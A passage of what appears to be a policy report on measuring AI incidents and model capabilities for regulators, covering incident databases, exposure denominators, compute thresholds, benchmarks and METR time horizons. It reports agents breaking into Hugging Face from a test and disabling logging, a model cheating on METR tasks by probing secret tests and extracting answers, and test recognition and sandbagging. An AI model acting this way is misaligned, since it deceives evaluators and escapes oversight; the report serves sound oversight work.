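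At least 15 of those 148 entries concern Kosovo. Reports of manipulated media around an election there led Atherton to search back through the local press, and the roundup includes a warning not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred. Without those 15, the increase would be 22%. Many of the other entries are also old. One describes an earthquake warning system that failed in February 2023, and another describes a scam dated to 2020. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* presents the database's entries as a yearly series, with a note that the true number is probably higher and that figures for past years can change.

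### What counts as one incident

Databases that include the same kinds of harm can still count different numbers of incidents. The AI Incident Database treats a new event as a "variant" if its causes, harms and type of system resemble those of an existing incident, according to *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025). A fraud technique that harms 500 people might therefore count as one incident with many variants. The OECD monitor groups news stories in a rolling four-day window, so renewed coverage a month later, for example when a victim's family sues, may count as a second incident.

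Mengesha and colleagues saw how much this matters when they searched for cases in which chatbots had encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm among American users. The OECD monitor returned 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about the general problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The AI Incident Database returned 2 matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the 12 covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm because two entries described widespread patterns. Depending on which counts are compared, the reported increase could be threefold, tenfold or several thousandfold.

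The total from combining incident databases depends on the rules for merging reports, because several reports often describe one event. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RiskNet*, put the AI Incident Database at about 5,000 reports and AIAAIC at more than 4,500. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged the same two databases and got 2,872 incidents. They told their language model to keep two records apart whenever it was unsure, reasoning that a wrong merge erases an incident while a missed one only leaves a duplicate. That rule is sensible for an archive, but it raises the count.

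They then screened out the OECD monitor's stories in which no harm had occurred or AI had played no part, and added the rest. The combined set had 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, of which 6,129 appeared only in the OECD monitor. The two submission-based databases contained less than a third of the total.

### Whether two readers agree

Sorting incidents into categories also introduces error. Some taxonomies group incidents by cause and others by harm. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies on the assumption that reasonable people will classify the same case differently, and that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. Broad labels can also be uninformative. For example, Ezell and colleagues mention a chatbot that insulted minority groups, with the cause recorded as "distributional bias".

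For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with AI research backgrounds rated the same 10 incidents using the same instructions. Their agreement, measured by a statistic called kappa, was 0.31 on the severity of harm and 0.56 on the risk level under the EU AI Act. Kappa is 1 when reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. If trained reviewers agree this little on severity, the number of "severe AI incidents" on a chart depends partly on who rated them.

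The tracker uses a language model to read incidents, and MIT tested eight models on the same incidents. Four did worse than chance at assigning the EU risk level. After the team rewrote the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched the two humans' level of agreement on all five of the tracker's taxonomies. But the team had tuned the instructions on the same 10 incidents, so it plans to check the result on new incidents set aside for that purpose.

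Allmendinger and colleagues report much better agreement. On 100 incidents, their main AI coder reached a kappa of 0.92 against a human, and two AI coders scored between 0.88 and 0.90 against each other on the type of risk. The study used a detailed codebook, and risk type is easier to judge than severity. Both AI coders were Anthropic models, so some of their agreement with each other may come from shared tendencies. These results suggest that an oversight body should count facts a reader can look up, such as whether anyone was injured, and be wary of severity scores unless several people have assigned them.

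### Estimating the incidents on no list

Two incomplete lists can sometimes reveal how much both have missed. Biologists use the method to count animals. They catch and tag some fish, release them, and later catch a second batch. If 60% of the second batch have tags, the first catch probably included about 60% of all the fish. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) gives the general reasoning. With n1 items on the first list, n2 on the second and some on both, the estimated total is

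total ≈ n1 × n2 / overlap

Suppose one database lists 60 incidents and another lists 40, with 24 on both. The estimated total is 60 × 40 / 24 = 100. The two databases together list 76 different incidents, so about 24 are missing from both. The first database includes 24 of the 40 incidents in the second, so its estimated detection rate is 60%.

This would be an excellent way to fill in the formula for AI, but it rests on assumptions that AI incidents mostly break:

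- Appearing on one list must not make an incident more likely to appear on the other. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor probably draw on largely the same news coverage. That makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small.
- Every incident must have the same chance of getting onto a list. If the 100 incidents in the example are the ones that reached the press, and another 100 happened inside companies and never came out, the method will still answer 100.
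- Somebody must match the records correctly. If the editors recognise only 12 of the 24 shared incidents, the estimate doubles to 200.
- The two lists must cover the same period and use the same definition, which AIAAIC and the OECD monitor don't.

Errors in matching push the estimate up and shared sources push it down, so nobody could tell whether the final figure was too high or too low. Statisticians can partly correct for these problems. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) models both the dependence between lists and the uneven chance of capture, but it reports that lists with little overlap remain a problem. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses several reporting systems and estimates the number of unrecorded incidents separately for each period or region. These methods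 help when every incident had some chance of being noticed, which isn't true of incidents that a developer kept to itself.

Company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) are a poor second source for counting incidents, even though companies can face liability for misleading statements in them. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to companies that had filed both before and after the event. The company reported the incident in 33 cases, or 1.7%. The filings are meant to inform investors about financial risks, and a single incident seldom matters much to a company the size of Alphabet. The sample also excluded OpenAI because it was private, although the researchers linked it to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet.

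An oversight body could build better lists by comparing developers' reports with those from the operators of systems that agents have entered, since a company like Hugging Face notices intrusions through its own monitoring. For events inside a developer, it could ask for two independent searches of the same logs, one by an automated monitor and one by people who haven't seen the monitor's results. Software engineers use the method similarly to estimate how many faults remain in a program. Two searches of the same logs would still miss events the logs didn't record.

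### A test against official records

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asks whether disease surveillance methods could make the press-based counts more useful. Health agencies also work with late and incomplete reports, and during an epidemic they often declare a phase, such as growth or decline, when they can't give a precise rate. The paper defines six phases for a type of AI incident, from no evidence that it has occurred to rare and under control. It adjusts counts for reporting delays, exposure and media attention, then looks for changes of phase.

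Self-driving cars offered a rare chance to check an incident database against mandatory reports. California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and their total autonomous miles each year. From January 2019 to February 2025, the AI Incident Database held at most four self-driving incidents in any month, while the state recorded as many as 22 collisions in a month.

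The two series were only weakly correlated (0.12, where 1 means perfect agreement), and shifting one by up to six months produced no statistically significant correlation. When the same rules assigned a phase to each month, the two sources agreed 15.3% of the time, against 9.7% expected by chance. The database had no incidents in more than half of the months. Incidents took an average of 170 days to enter it, so the latest months will tend to look safer than they were.

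Some of the mismatch may come from scope, since the database's series included crashes involving driver-assistance features and crashes in other states. The paper also gives the overlap as 85 months, though its dates span 74. Correcting these flaws would probably not raise the correlation from 0.12 to a useful level.

The paper argues that experts can still learn from the database by reading its entries individually. From the entries alone, it identifies Waymo's arrival on California's roads, the expansion of its competitor Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after an accident in October 2023. These findings are useful, but they show changes in how much driving took place. To draw conclusions about risk, the paper assumes that companies rarely make their cars less safe, which is one of the things a regulator would want to find out. The researchers also already knew the industry's history.

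Incidents per month stayed flat, while incidents per million autonomous miles appeared to fall, based on the state's mileage figures. The fall was not statistically significant, because random variation alone would produce a trend that strong about 27% of the time. The data therefore do not establish that the cars became safer, but a flat count while mileage grew gives no sign that they became more dangerous.

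No official record of exposure exists for deepfakes, so the paper used the number of "stars", or bookmarks, that software developers had given to eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. It concluded that deepfake incidents rose in March 2022 and stayed higher, and this result held when the team varied its statistical settings. But bookmarks are a weak stand-in for the number of deepfakes people make, and varying the settings doesn't test that. The paper says that its results describe patterns of reporting rather than risk per use.

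Careless readings of incident data spread quickly. In early 2026, a post on the AI Incident Database's blog said that deepfake fraud was now "a default business model". Four days later, *The Guardian* reported that a "study" had found such fraud taking place on an industrial scale. Official data would help, but few countries collect them. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

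### Crashes, disengagements and miles

In road vehicle crash reporting, the choice of denominator can change the result. In 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving or driver-assistance system was running within 30 seconds of the impact. The order doesn't require them to report miles driven. NHTSA warns that the figures are not adjusted for exposure and that companies differ in how they learn of crashes. As with developers A and B, a carmaker whose vehicles transmit data automatically learns of far more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints, so it reports more.

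A change in reporting rules can also look like a change in safety. In June 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes whose only serious consequence was that a vehicle needed towing. Comparing totals from before and after that date without removing those crashes will show an improvement that may not be real.

For years, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report their miles driven and their disengagements, the times when the software failed or the safety driver had to take over. Journalists ranked the companies by miles per disengagement. In the 2019 figures, Baidu came out ahead of Waymo, with about 18,000 miles per disengagement against 13,000. But Baidu had only 6 disengagements in about 108,000 miles, while Waymo had 110 in 1.45 million. With so few events, Baidu's true average could easily have been below 9,000 miles or above 40,000.

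The larger problem was the event the state chose to count. A cautious driver who takes over at the first doubt raises the rate, and a company can lower it by telling drivers to wait or by testing on empty suburban roads. The measure thus penalised caution, which a regulator would want from a test driver. Counting how often engineers stopped an AI agent would have the same defect.

Injury crashes per mile are a better measure because companies have less discretion over what counts and human drivers provide a comparison. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, as *Fortune* reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). That mileage is close to the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated for deaths, but it supports a much firmer conclusion about injuries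 because they are far more common.

Waymo has to report its crashes, while many human drivers never call the police. NHTSA has estimated that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so an analyst has to raise the human crash rate before comparing it with Waymo's. The comparison must also use human drivers on similar roads, because crashes per mile are much lower on motorways than in city traffic. Waymo produced the analysis itself, but outsiders can check its crash counts against the reports it files with NHTSA. No equivalent check exists for AI agents, and nobody knows how often human employees use a password they shouldn't per million hours of work, so that rate can't serve as a baseline.

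### Scale without comparability

The EU's Digital Services Act has produced one of the largest collections of self-reported data. Whenever an online platform removes or restricts a user's content, it must explain why, and all but the smallest platforms must send that explanation to a public database run by the European Commission. The largest platforms began submitting explanations in September 2023 and the rest in February 2024.

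*The DSA's Transparency Database* (Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci, 2023) examined the 353 million records that eight social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. The platforms only partly followed the database's structure, which didn't suit everything they had to report. Comparing the records with the platforms' own transparency reports showed that a remarkable share of the data was inconsistent, with the most inconsistencies in X's data.

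Even perfect records would be hard to compare. The database counts decisions to act, so a platform that removes more posts may have more harmful content, stricter rules or better detection. The records contain no denominator, such as the number of posts. The unit of counting is also unclear, since a platform that closes an account with 500 posts might reasonably file one record or 501. The Commission later introduced common templates for platforms' transparency reports and aligned the database's categories with them from July 2025. Common categories remove one source of confusion, but the records still don't measure how much harmful content a platform missed.

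AI oversight bodies will receive a handful of reports, so they can settle these matters in advance. CSET's review of reporting systems in other industries found the same weaknesses in American health care, a field with far less data. Voluntary reporting there missed incidents and produced figures that nobody could compare.

### Choosing a denominator for AI

Miles driven are a good denominator for car crash rates because nearly every crash involves a moving vehicle and odometer readings are hard to dispute. The 600K report on chemical accidents had no comparable denominator. American nuclear regulators count unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of reactor operation. For AI, the right denominator depends on the kind of incident.

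For chatbots, the natural unit is a conversation of the relevant type. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that American users had about 4 million conversations with chatbots in 2024 in which they sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and 12 million in 2025. They estimated that the chatbot gave a harmful or inadequate response in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of conversations with such a response grew by about two-thirds, while the rate fell from 60% to 33%.

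Both movements matter, since a health agency planning services needs the total and a regulator judging the product needs the rate. The evidence is weak, however, because it applies OpenAI's published percentages to every chatbot company. The harm figures are also probably too high, because OpenAI measured its responses on conversations it had selected as challenging. After allowing for uncertainty in their estimates, the researchers gave a 59% chance that the rate was falling while use grew.

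Three denominators are plausible for agents:

| Denominator | What it measures | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours | Time that agents spend working | Speed: a model that does twice as much per hour may have twice the incidents per hour with no change per task. Hours of harmless reading count the same as hours with access to live systems. |
| Sessions | Separate tasks or conversations | Length: a session may last a minute or three days, and a developer can lower its rate by splitting one job into ten sessions. |
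| Privileged actions | Uses of passwords, deletions, changes to permissions and transfers of data to outside systems | Harm that needed no special access, and anything the agent did after logging stopped. The developer decides what counts as privileged. |

The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose two more hypothetical developers, D and E, each have four incidents in a quarter and notice all of them.

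| | Developer D | Developer E |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours | 2 million | 1 million |
| Sessions | 400,000 | 1 million |
| Privileged actions | 1 million | 4 million |
| Incidents per million agent-hours | 2 | 4 |
| Incidents per million sessions | 10 | 4 |
| Incidents per million privileged actions | 4 | 1 |

E looks twice as dangerous as D when incidents are counted per hour, but a quarter as dangerous when they are counted per privileged action. E's agents may handle sensitive systems all day with few mistakes, while D's do mostly routine work and make mistakes on the rare occasions when they touch something important. D could also have tightly restricted its agents' permissions, which is good practice but raises its rate per privileged action by shrinking the denominator. A company could therefore lower that rate by giving its agents more permissions.

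For break-ins like those of 2026, privileged actions are the closest equivalent to miles travelled, because they count the moments when an agent could have done that kind of damage. They are also the easiest figure to get wrong, since they depend on logging that an agent may have stopped. Agent-hours are cruder but harder to distort, because an auditor can check them against the company's computing records. An oversight body would do better to ask for both, and agent-hours would be more useful if developers split them by whether the agent could reach the internet or live systems.

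The exposure must also cover the same activity as the incidents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in a test, so dividing that incident by hours of customer use would produce a meaningless rate. A developer that counted escapes from tests but not test hours would look worse than it was, and one that counted neither would hide the activity where some of the most serious known incidents began.

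Developers should report incident counts and exposure separately and let the oversight body calculate the rates. A ratio alone doesn't show how few incidents it is based on, and nobody can combine ratios from different companies or recalculate them when a definition changes. With the raw figures and an estimate of each developer's detection rate, the oversight body could do the same calculation for real companies as for A and B. With a dozen developers and a few incidents a year, it will often have to report that the difference between two developers could be due to chance.

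## Measuring what a model can do

An oversight body may see too few incidents in a year to compare developers, but a developer can run the same capability test hundreds of times in a week. Capability metrics can also reveal a danger before anyone is hurt. But tests differ from real-world use, and a low score may mean only that the testers failed to bring out the model's full ability.

### Training compute

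Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate multiplies the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) by the tokens (word fragments) in its training data, and by six. Each token requires about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to correct the model afterwards. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 2.4 × 10^25 operations.

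That model would count as a systemic-risk model in the EU, where the AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25, but not as a frontier model in California, New York or Illinois, where the threshold is 10^26. Crossing the EU threshold only creates a presumption. A provider can argue that its model is safe enough to avoid the label, and the Commission can apply the label to a model below the threshold. The state thresholds stay fixed until legislators change them.

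Training compute helps a government decide who has to report, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, when there is no model to test. Compute also leaves records, such as chip purchases and electricity bills, that an auditor could examine. But it measures what goes into a model, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute.

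In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed more of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms than to compute, although he called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

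If Kaplan counts operations the way California's SB 53 does, most of those Claude models are not frontier models under that law. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer as long as it had trained at least one model above the threshold. But the duties to publish a risk summary with each new model and to report critical safety incidents depend on whether the model involved is a frontier model. Anthropic publishes long safety documents anyway, but a less careful company with an equally capable model would not have to.

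The counting rules are also open to dispute. SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) in the total. It doesn't mention the operations a larger model uses to write training data for a smaller one, which can pass on capability with little compute.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match a 2025 model trained with 10^26 operations by using about 1.7 × 10^25 operations in 2026 and 2.8 × 10^24 in 2027, which is below even the EU's threshold of 10^25. The estimate is an average and may not hold for every kind of model, but an error of a factor of two would delay the problem by only a few months.

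Lowering the threshold every year would keep up with improvements in algorithms, but it would also cover more and more companies whose models are far behind the best. A better rule would keep compute as a simple first filter and let an agency add a model because of what it can do, as the Commission may. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. The California Department of Technology must favour definitions that outsiders can verify, but outsiders' compute estimates put some models on the wrong side of the threshold.

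### Benchmark scores and combined indices

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is usually the share of tasks the model solves. Benchmarks are most useful for deciding whether a new model improves on the last one enough to need new safety work. But percentages are a poor guide to the size of the improvement because they bunch together near 0% and 100%.

Item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who sat different exams, deals with this by giving each model an ability and each task a difficulty:

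P(solve) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. When θ equals b, the model solves the task half the time. Suppose three models take an easy test (b = 1) and a hard one (b = 3), with a = 2 for both.

| Model | Ability (θ) | Score on the easy test | Score on the hard test |
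|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| Y | 3 | 98% | 50% |
| Z | 4 | 99.8% | 88% |

Y is ahead of X by the same amount as Z is ahead of Y, and the hard test shows a gain of 38 points each time. On the easy test the second gain is less than two points, so a regulator who saw only that test would think progress had stopped. This is saturation, which happens when the best models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer show much improvement.

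The formula can also put models on the same scale when they were never given the same test. If a fourth model was given only the easy test and scored 73%, its ability must be about 1.5, and it would probably solve about 5% of the hard test. In practice nobody knows the difficulties in advance, so statisticians take a table of all the models' scores on all the benchmarks, with many blanks, and find the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the scores.

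The research organisation Epoch AI combines benchmarks in this way in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which builds on the work of Ho and colleagues. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 153.99, with an interval from 151.54 to 158.38. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, because adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. A score of 154 is therefore informative only when compared with another model's score. Given the width of the interval, two models a couple of points apart may well be equally able.

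Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch fitted several curves to each of four capability measures and checked which best predicted held-back data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

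Saying "twice as fast" means assuming that every point on the scale is worth the same. In the formula, each extra point does multiply the odds of solving a given task by the same factor. But a point could add very little danger on one part of the scale and a great deal on another, such as where a model first becomes able to finish an attack without help.

A single index also treats ability as a single quantity, so a model that improved greatly in virology and slightly in everything else would rise about as much as one that improved evenly. The index is therefore useful to the Department of Technology, which has to identify the models at the frontier, but nearly useless to an official worried about pathogens.

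Developers now keep private versions of capability indexes. Anthropic introduced one in the safety tests for Claude Mythos Preview, combining internal and public benchmarks, according to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. METR examined the results from inside the company in autumn 2026 and found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7. METR's was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

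METR added that the index could overstate improvement because it covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. It also said that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later speed-up look larger. Whether AI tools caused the speed-up is a separate question. An oversight body that receives an index number should at least get lists of the tests and models behind it, including unreleased models, because adding a few models was enough to change the result.

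### Time horizons

METR proposed a measure with a more natural unit in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes with a stated probability. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to do them against the clock and averages the successful times, or has an expert estimate the time if nobody has finished the task. The model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

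P(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is almost the item-response formula, with ln h as ability and ln t as difficulty, except that difficulty comes from human working time. The result is therefore in hours, which a legislator can understand without a statistician's help.

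The 50% horizon is h, and the 80% horizon is shorter, at h × (1/4)^(1/β). For a model with h = 10 hours and β = 1, the 80% horizon is 2.5 hours. If β is 0.6, it falls to about one hour, so the same model could be reported as having a horizon of ten hours or one hour, depending on the success rate chosen.

A time horizon is not how long the model can run by itself, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on each two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

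METR also discloses that its human comparison group is made up of skilled contractors, with about five years' experience on average, who start each task without prior context, like new hires. Someone who already knew the project would be faster, so the horizons probably overstate how much of an experienced employee's work a model can do. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin goes much further, arguing that the tasks are too contrived and the group of human testers too small and unrepresentative for the result to reveal much about AI's effect on the economy.

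A newer objection uses internal company data. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that figures from OpenAI and Google show agents completing much shorter pieces of real work than the benchmark trend implies. The time horizon at 80% success on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart had projected.

These objections are strong against reading the horizon as a number of hours of ordinary work. They are weaker against using it to compare one model with the next on the same tasks, which would be its main use for an oversight body.

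The type of task matters even for a simple trigger. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, suggest that governments should revise their assumptions when AI systems can complete several-week software projects on their own. By mid-2026 this had happened for some projects and not for others. In METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could recreate complex programs that would take people weeks when progress was easy to check, but they were much weaker at work that needed strategic judgement. An official using this trigger would need to know which kind of project it meant.

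### When the test runs out

To find where a model starts to fail, METR needs tasks that the model fails. In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The next month METR reported that the new suite was nearly saturated.

That spring, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached the upper limit of what METR's task suite could measure. METR estimated its 50% time horizon at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, so the upper part of the curve rested on very little data. In May, METR added a notice to its results page warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

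When a model is near the ceiling of a test, small decisions by the analyst have large effects. In March 2026 a METR researcher reanalysed the results for Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest time horizon, about 12 hours. Excluding the roughly 15% of tasks that were public reduced it to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from a few optimisation problems on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

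The researcher also altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. A few careless failures on trivial tasks had flattened the whole curve, which lengthened the horizon. The human times are also noisy, since about a fifth of the times for individual attempts were off by more than a factor of three in either direction.

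The same analysis casts doubt on the second reading. A version of the statistical model that gave every AI system the same slope predicted unseen tasks better than the standard version. If all slopes are equal, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, and reporting both adds no information beyond reporting one.

Cheating did the most damage to the measurements. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in a trial submission to find out what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

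| Treatment of the cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure |

The upper bound of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR said that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. If OpenAI had been required to report only "the model's time horizon", it could truthfully have reported any of them.

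Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) give METR's latest position in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November, and add that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR has therefore been relying on a wider range of evidence. For its first joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published in May, it used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies about how they use agents. In September METR had 10 business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks, including a contest in AI engineering and a task that involved judging a set of conceptual arguments.

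The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a measure in dollars that METR has also tried, the "expenditure horizon". METR compares how much a person and an AI agent each spend to get the same improvement, and the horizon is the budget at which they do equally well. The first trial used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors had spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, an estimate that METR calls very uncertain. With budgets of up to $10,000 a run, six AI models had horizons between $0 and $3,300.

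This measure has no pass mark, so a model cannot reach the measure's limit by passing the longest task. But it covers only one contest, and like the other horizon, it depends on an unreliable estimate of what people can do.

### Threshold findings

METR could not give GPT-5.6 Sol a reliable score, but it still judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and fell below the level that OpenAI calls "Critical" for self-improvement. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend.

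A threshold finding is a yes-or-no answer to a question, set in advance, about a dangerous capability. Most of these questions concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, or AI research. A typical one is whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a biological weapon.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three ways that developers assess a model's capabilities. The least demanding is to compare the new model with one already judged safe. If it does worse on every relevant benchmark, it is probably safe too. The next is to identify an obstacle that stops most would-be attackers, such as laboratory technique, and test whether the model removes it. The most direct is to simulate much of the attack with harmless materials and see whether people do better with the model than without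 it.

Simulations give the most relevant evidence, but they are slow and usually small. Suppose 30 novices attempt a laboratory procedure with the model's help and 30 attempt it without. Nine succeed with help and three without. The model appears to triple the success rate, but if it made no difference, chance would still produce a gap this large about one time in ten. A developer could reasonably treat the result as a warning or as inconclusive.

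Anthropic's findings for Claude Opus 5.5 show what a good answer contains. Its *System Card* (2026) treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities, which concern making known chemical and biological weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which concern new ones. Anthropic's stated reason is that the model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and kept several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for that model. Anthropic then applied the same extra biological safeguards it uses on other models with comparable abilities.

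A regulator can do more with a finding like this than with "the model scored 81% on a biology test". No law states what an official should do at 81%, and the same model would have scored lower on a harder version of the test. A finding leads to an action, and the official can check that the developer took it. Findings can also rest on several kinds of evidence, so they remain useful when one benchmark stops being informative. They are safer to publish too, since the details of a biological weapons test may help an attacker.

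One drawback of findings is that the developer usually writes the question. One company's "Critical" and another's "CB-2" are different levels, so two developers may both honestly answer "no" about quite different models. A "no" also doesn't show how close the model came to the level. Developers have strong commercial reasons to prefer "no" when the evidence is mixed, as in the laboratory example.

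Regulators can reduce these problems by requiring companies to report their evidence and what result would have changed their answer. Anthropic's biological finding comes close to this because it rests on named weaknesses in the model. If its next model overcomes them, the company will have to change its answer or find a new reason. The summary of its cyber finding is weaker. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Anthropic's earlier models on every cyber test in the card, and the company saw "no indication" that the model could develop novel offensive capabilities, but a reader of the summary can't tell what would have counted as an indication.

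### Why a low score may be wrong

A finding that a model lacks a capability is reliable only if the test drew out the model's best performance. Drawing out that performance is called elicitation. Testers choose the instructions, the tools, the time limit and the software that lets the model act as an agent, and a poor choice of any of these lowers the score.

Refusals are the simplest way a score can understate what a model can do. If a model declines 40 of 100 questions about dangerous chemistry and gets 48 of the other 60 right, it scores 48% but could answer closer to 80% correctly. Someone who got around the refusals would get correct answers at the higher rate, so testers often ask for a version without the usual safeguards, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

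The number of attempts matters just as much. An agent that breaks into a test server in 10% of its tries has about an 88% chance of getting in at least once over 20 tries. The 88% figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying without being noticed, while the 10% figure is more relevant to a company deciding whether to trust the agent with ordinary work.

Contamination pushes scores the other way, because a model may be remembering test questions or answers from its training data. Sarma and colleagues report evidence of contamination in widely used tests and add that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. They recommend tests with new questions every month and question sets hidden from developers. (Language models drafted most of their text, under the direction of RAND researchers who checked it.) However, outsiders can't judge whether a secret test is any good.

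Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment to a substantial degree. Such a model could deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, and a developer looking only at the score would see an ordinary failure. Testers can read the model's reasoning for signs of sandbagging, or check whether customers report abilities that the tests missed. METR warned that it may become more worried if future models show far fewer signs of bad behaviour, because those models may have learned to avoid detection.

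Success on a task is stronger evidence about a model's ability than failure. If a model solves a task without cheating, and the answer was not in its training data, it can do that task. Failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, but it may also result from a bad prompt, too little time, a refusal or deliberate underperformance. An oversight body should therefore expect more evidence for a claim that a model cannot do something than for a claim that it can.

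### What has to come with a score

Two scores are comparable only if the testers made the same choices, so a reported score needs a record of those choices. The entries below are for a hypothetical test of hacking skill.

| Detail | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Final version, with refusal training removed |
| Test | 40 break-in tasks, version 2; 28 published, 12 secret |
| Tools | Command line, no internet; agent software and instructions attached |
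| Limits | 8 hours and 5 million tokens for each attempt |
| Attempts | 10 for each task |
| Result | Solved 22 of 40 tasks at least once, and 14 in more than half of the attempts |
| Uncertainty | 40% to 69% for tasks solved at least once |
| Refusals | 3 of 400 attempts |
| Cheating | 9 attempts, counted as failures; counting them as successes gives 25 of 40 |
| Contamination | Two published tasks found in the training data; without them, 20 of 38 |
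| Signs of test recognition | The model's reasoning mentioned a test in 31% of attempts |
| Comparison | Previous model, same settings: 15 of 40. Human experts, 8 hours: 30 of 40 |

A developer already has nearly all of this, because its staff need it to run the test. The exception is the comparison with the previous model. Agent software improves every few months, so last year's published score came from weaker software, and comparing it with this year's would overstate the new model's improvement. To tell how much of the gain from 15 tasks to 22 came from the model, the developer has to pay to run the old model again with the new software.

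## Measuring AI use inside the developer

Developers run most of their published tests when they are about to release a model, and the state laws require the public risk summary at the same point. The laws don't require one for a model that stays inside the company, even if it writes most of the company's code.

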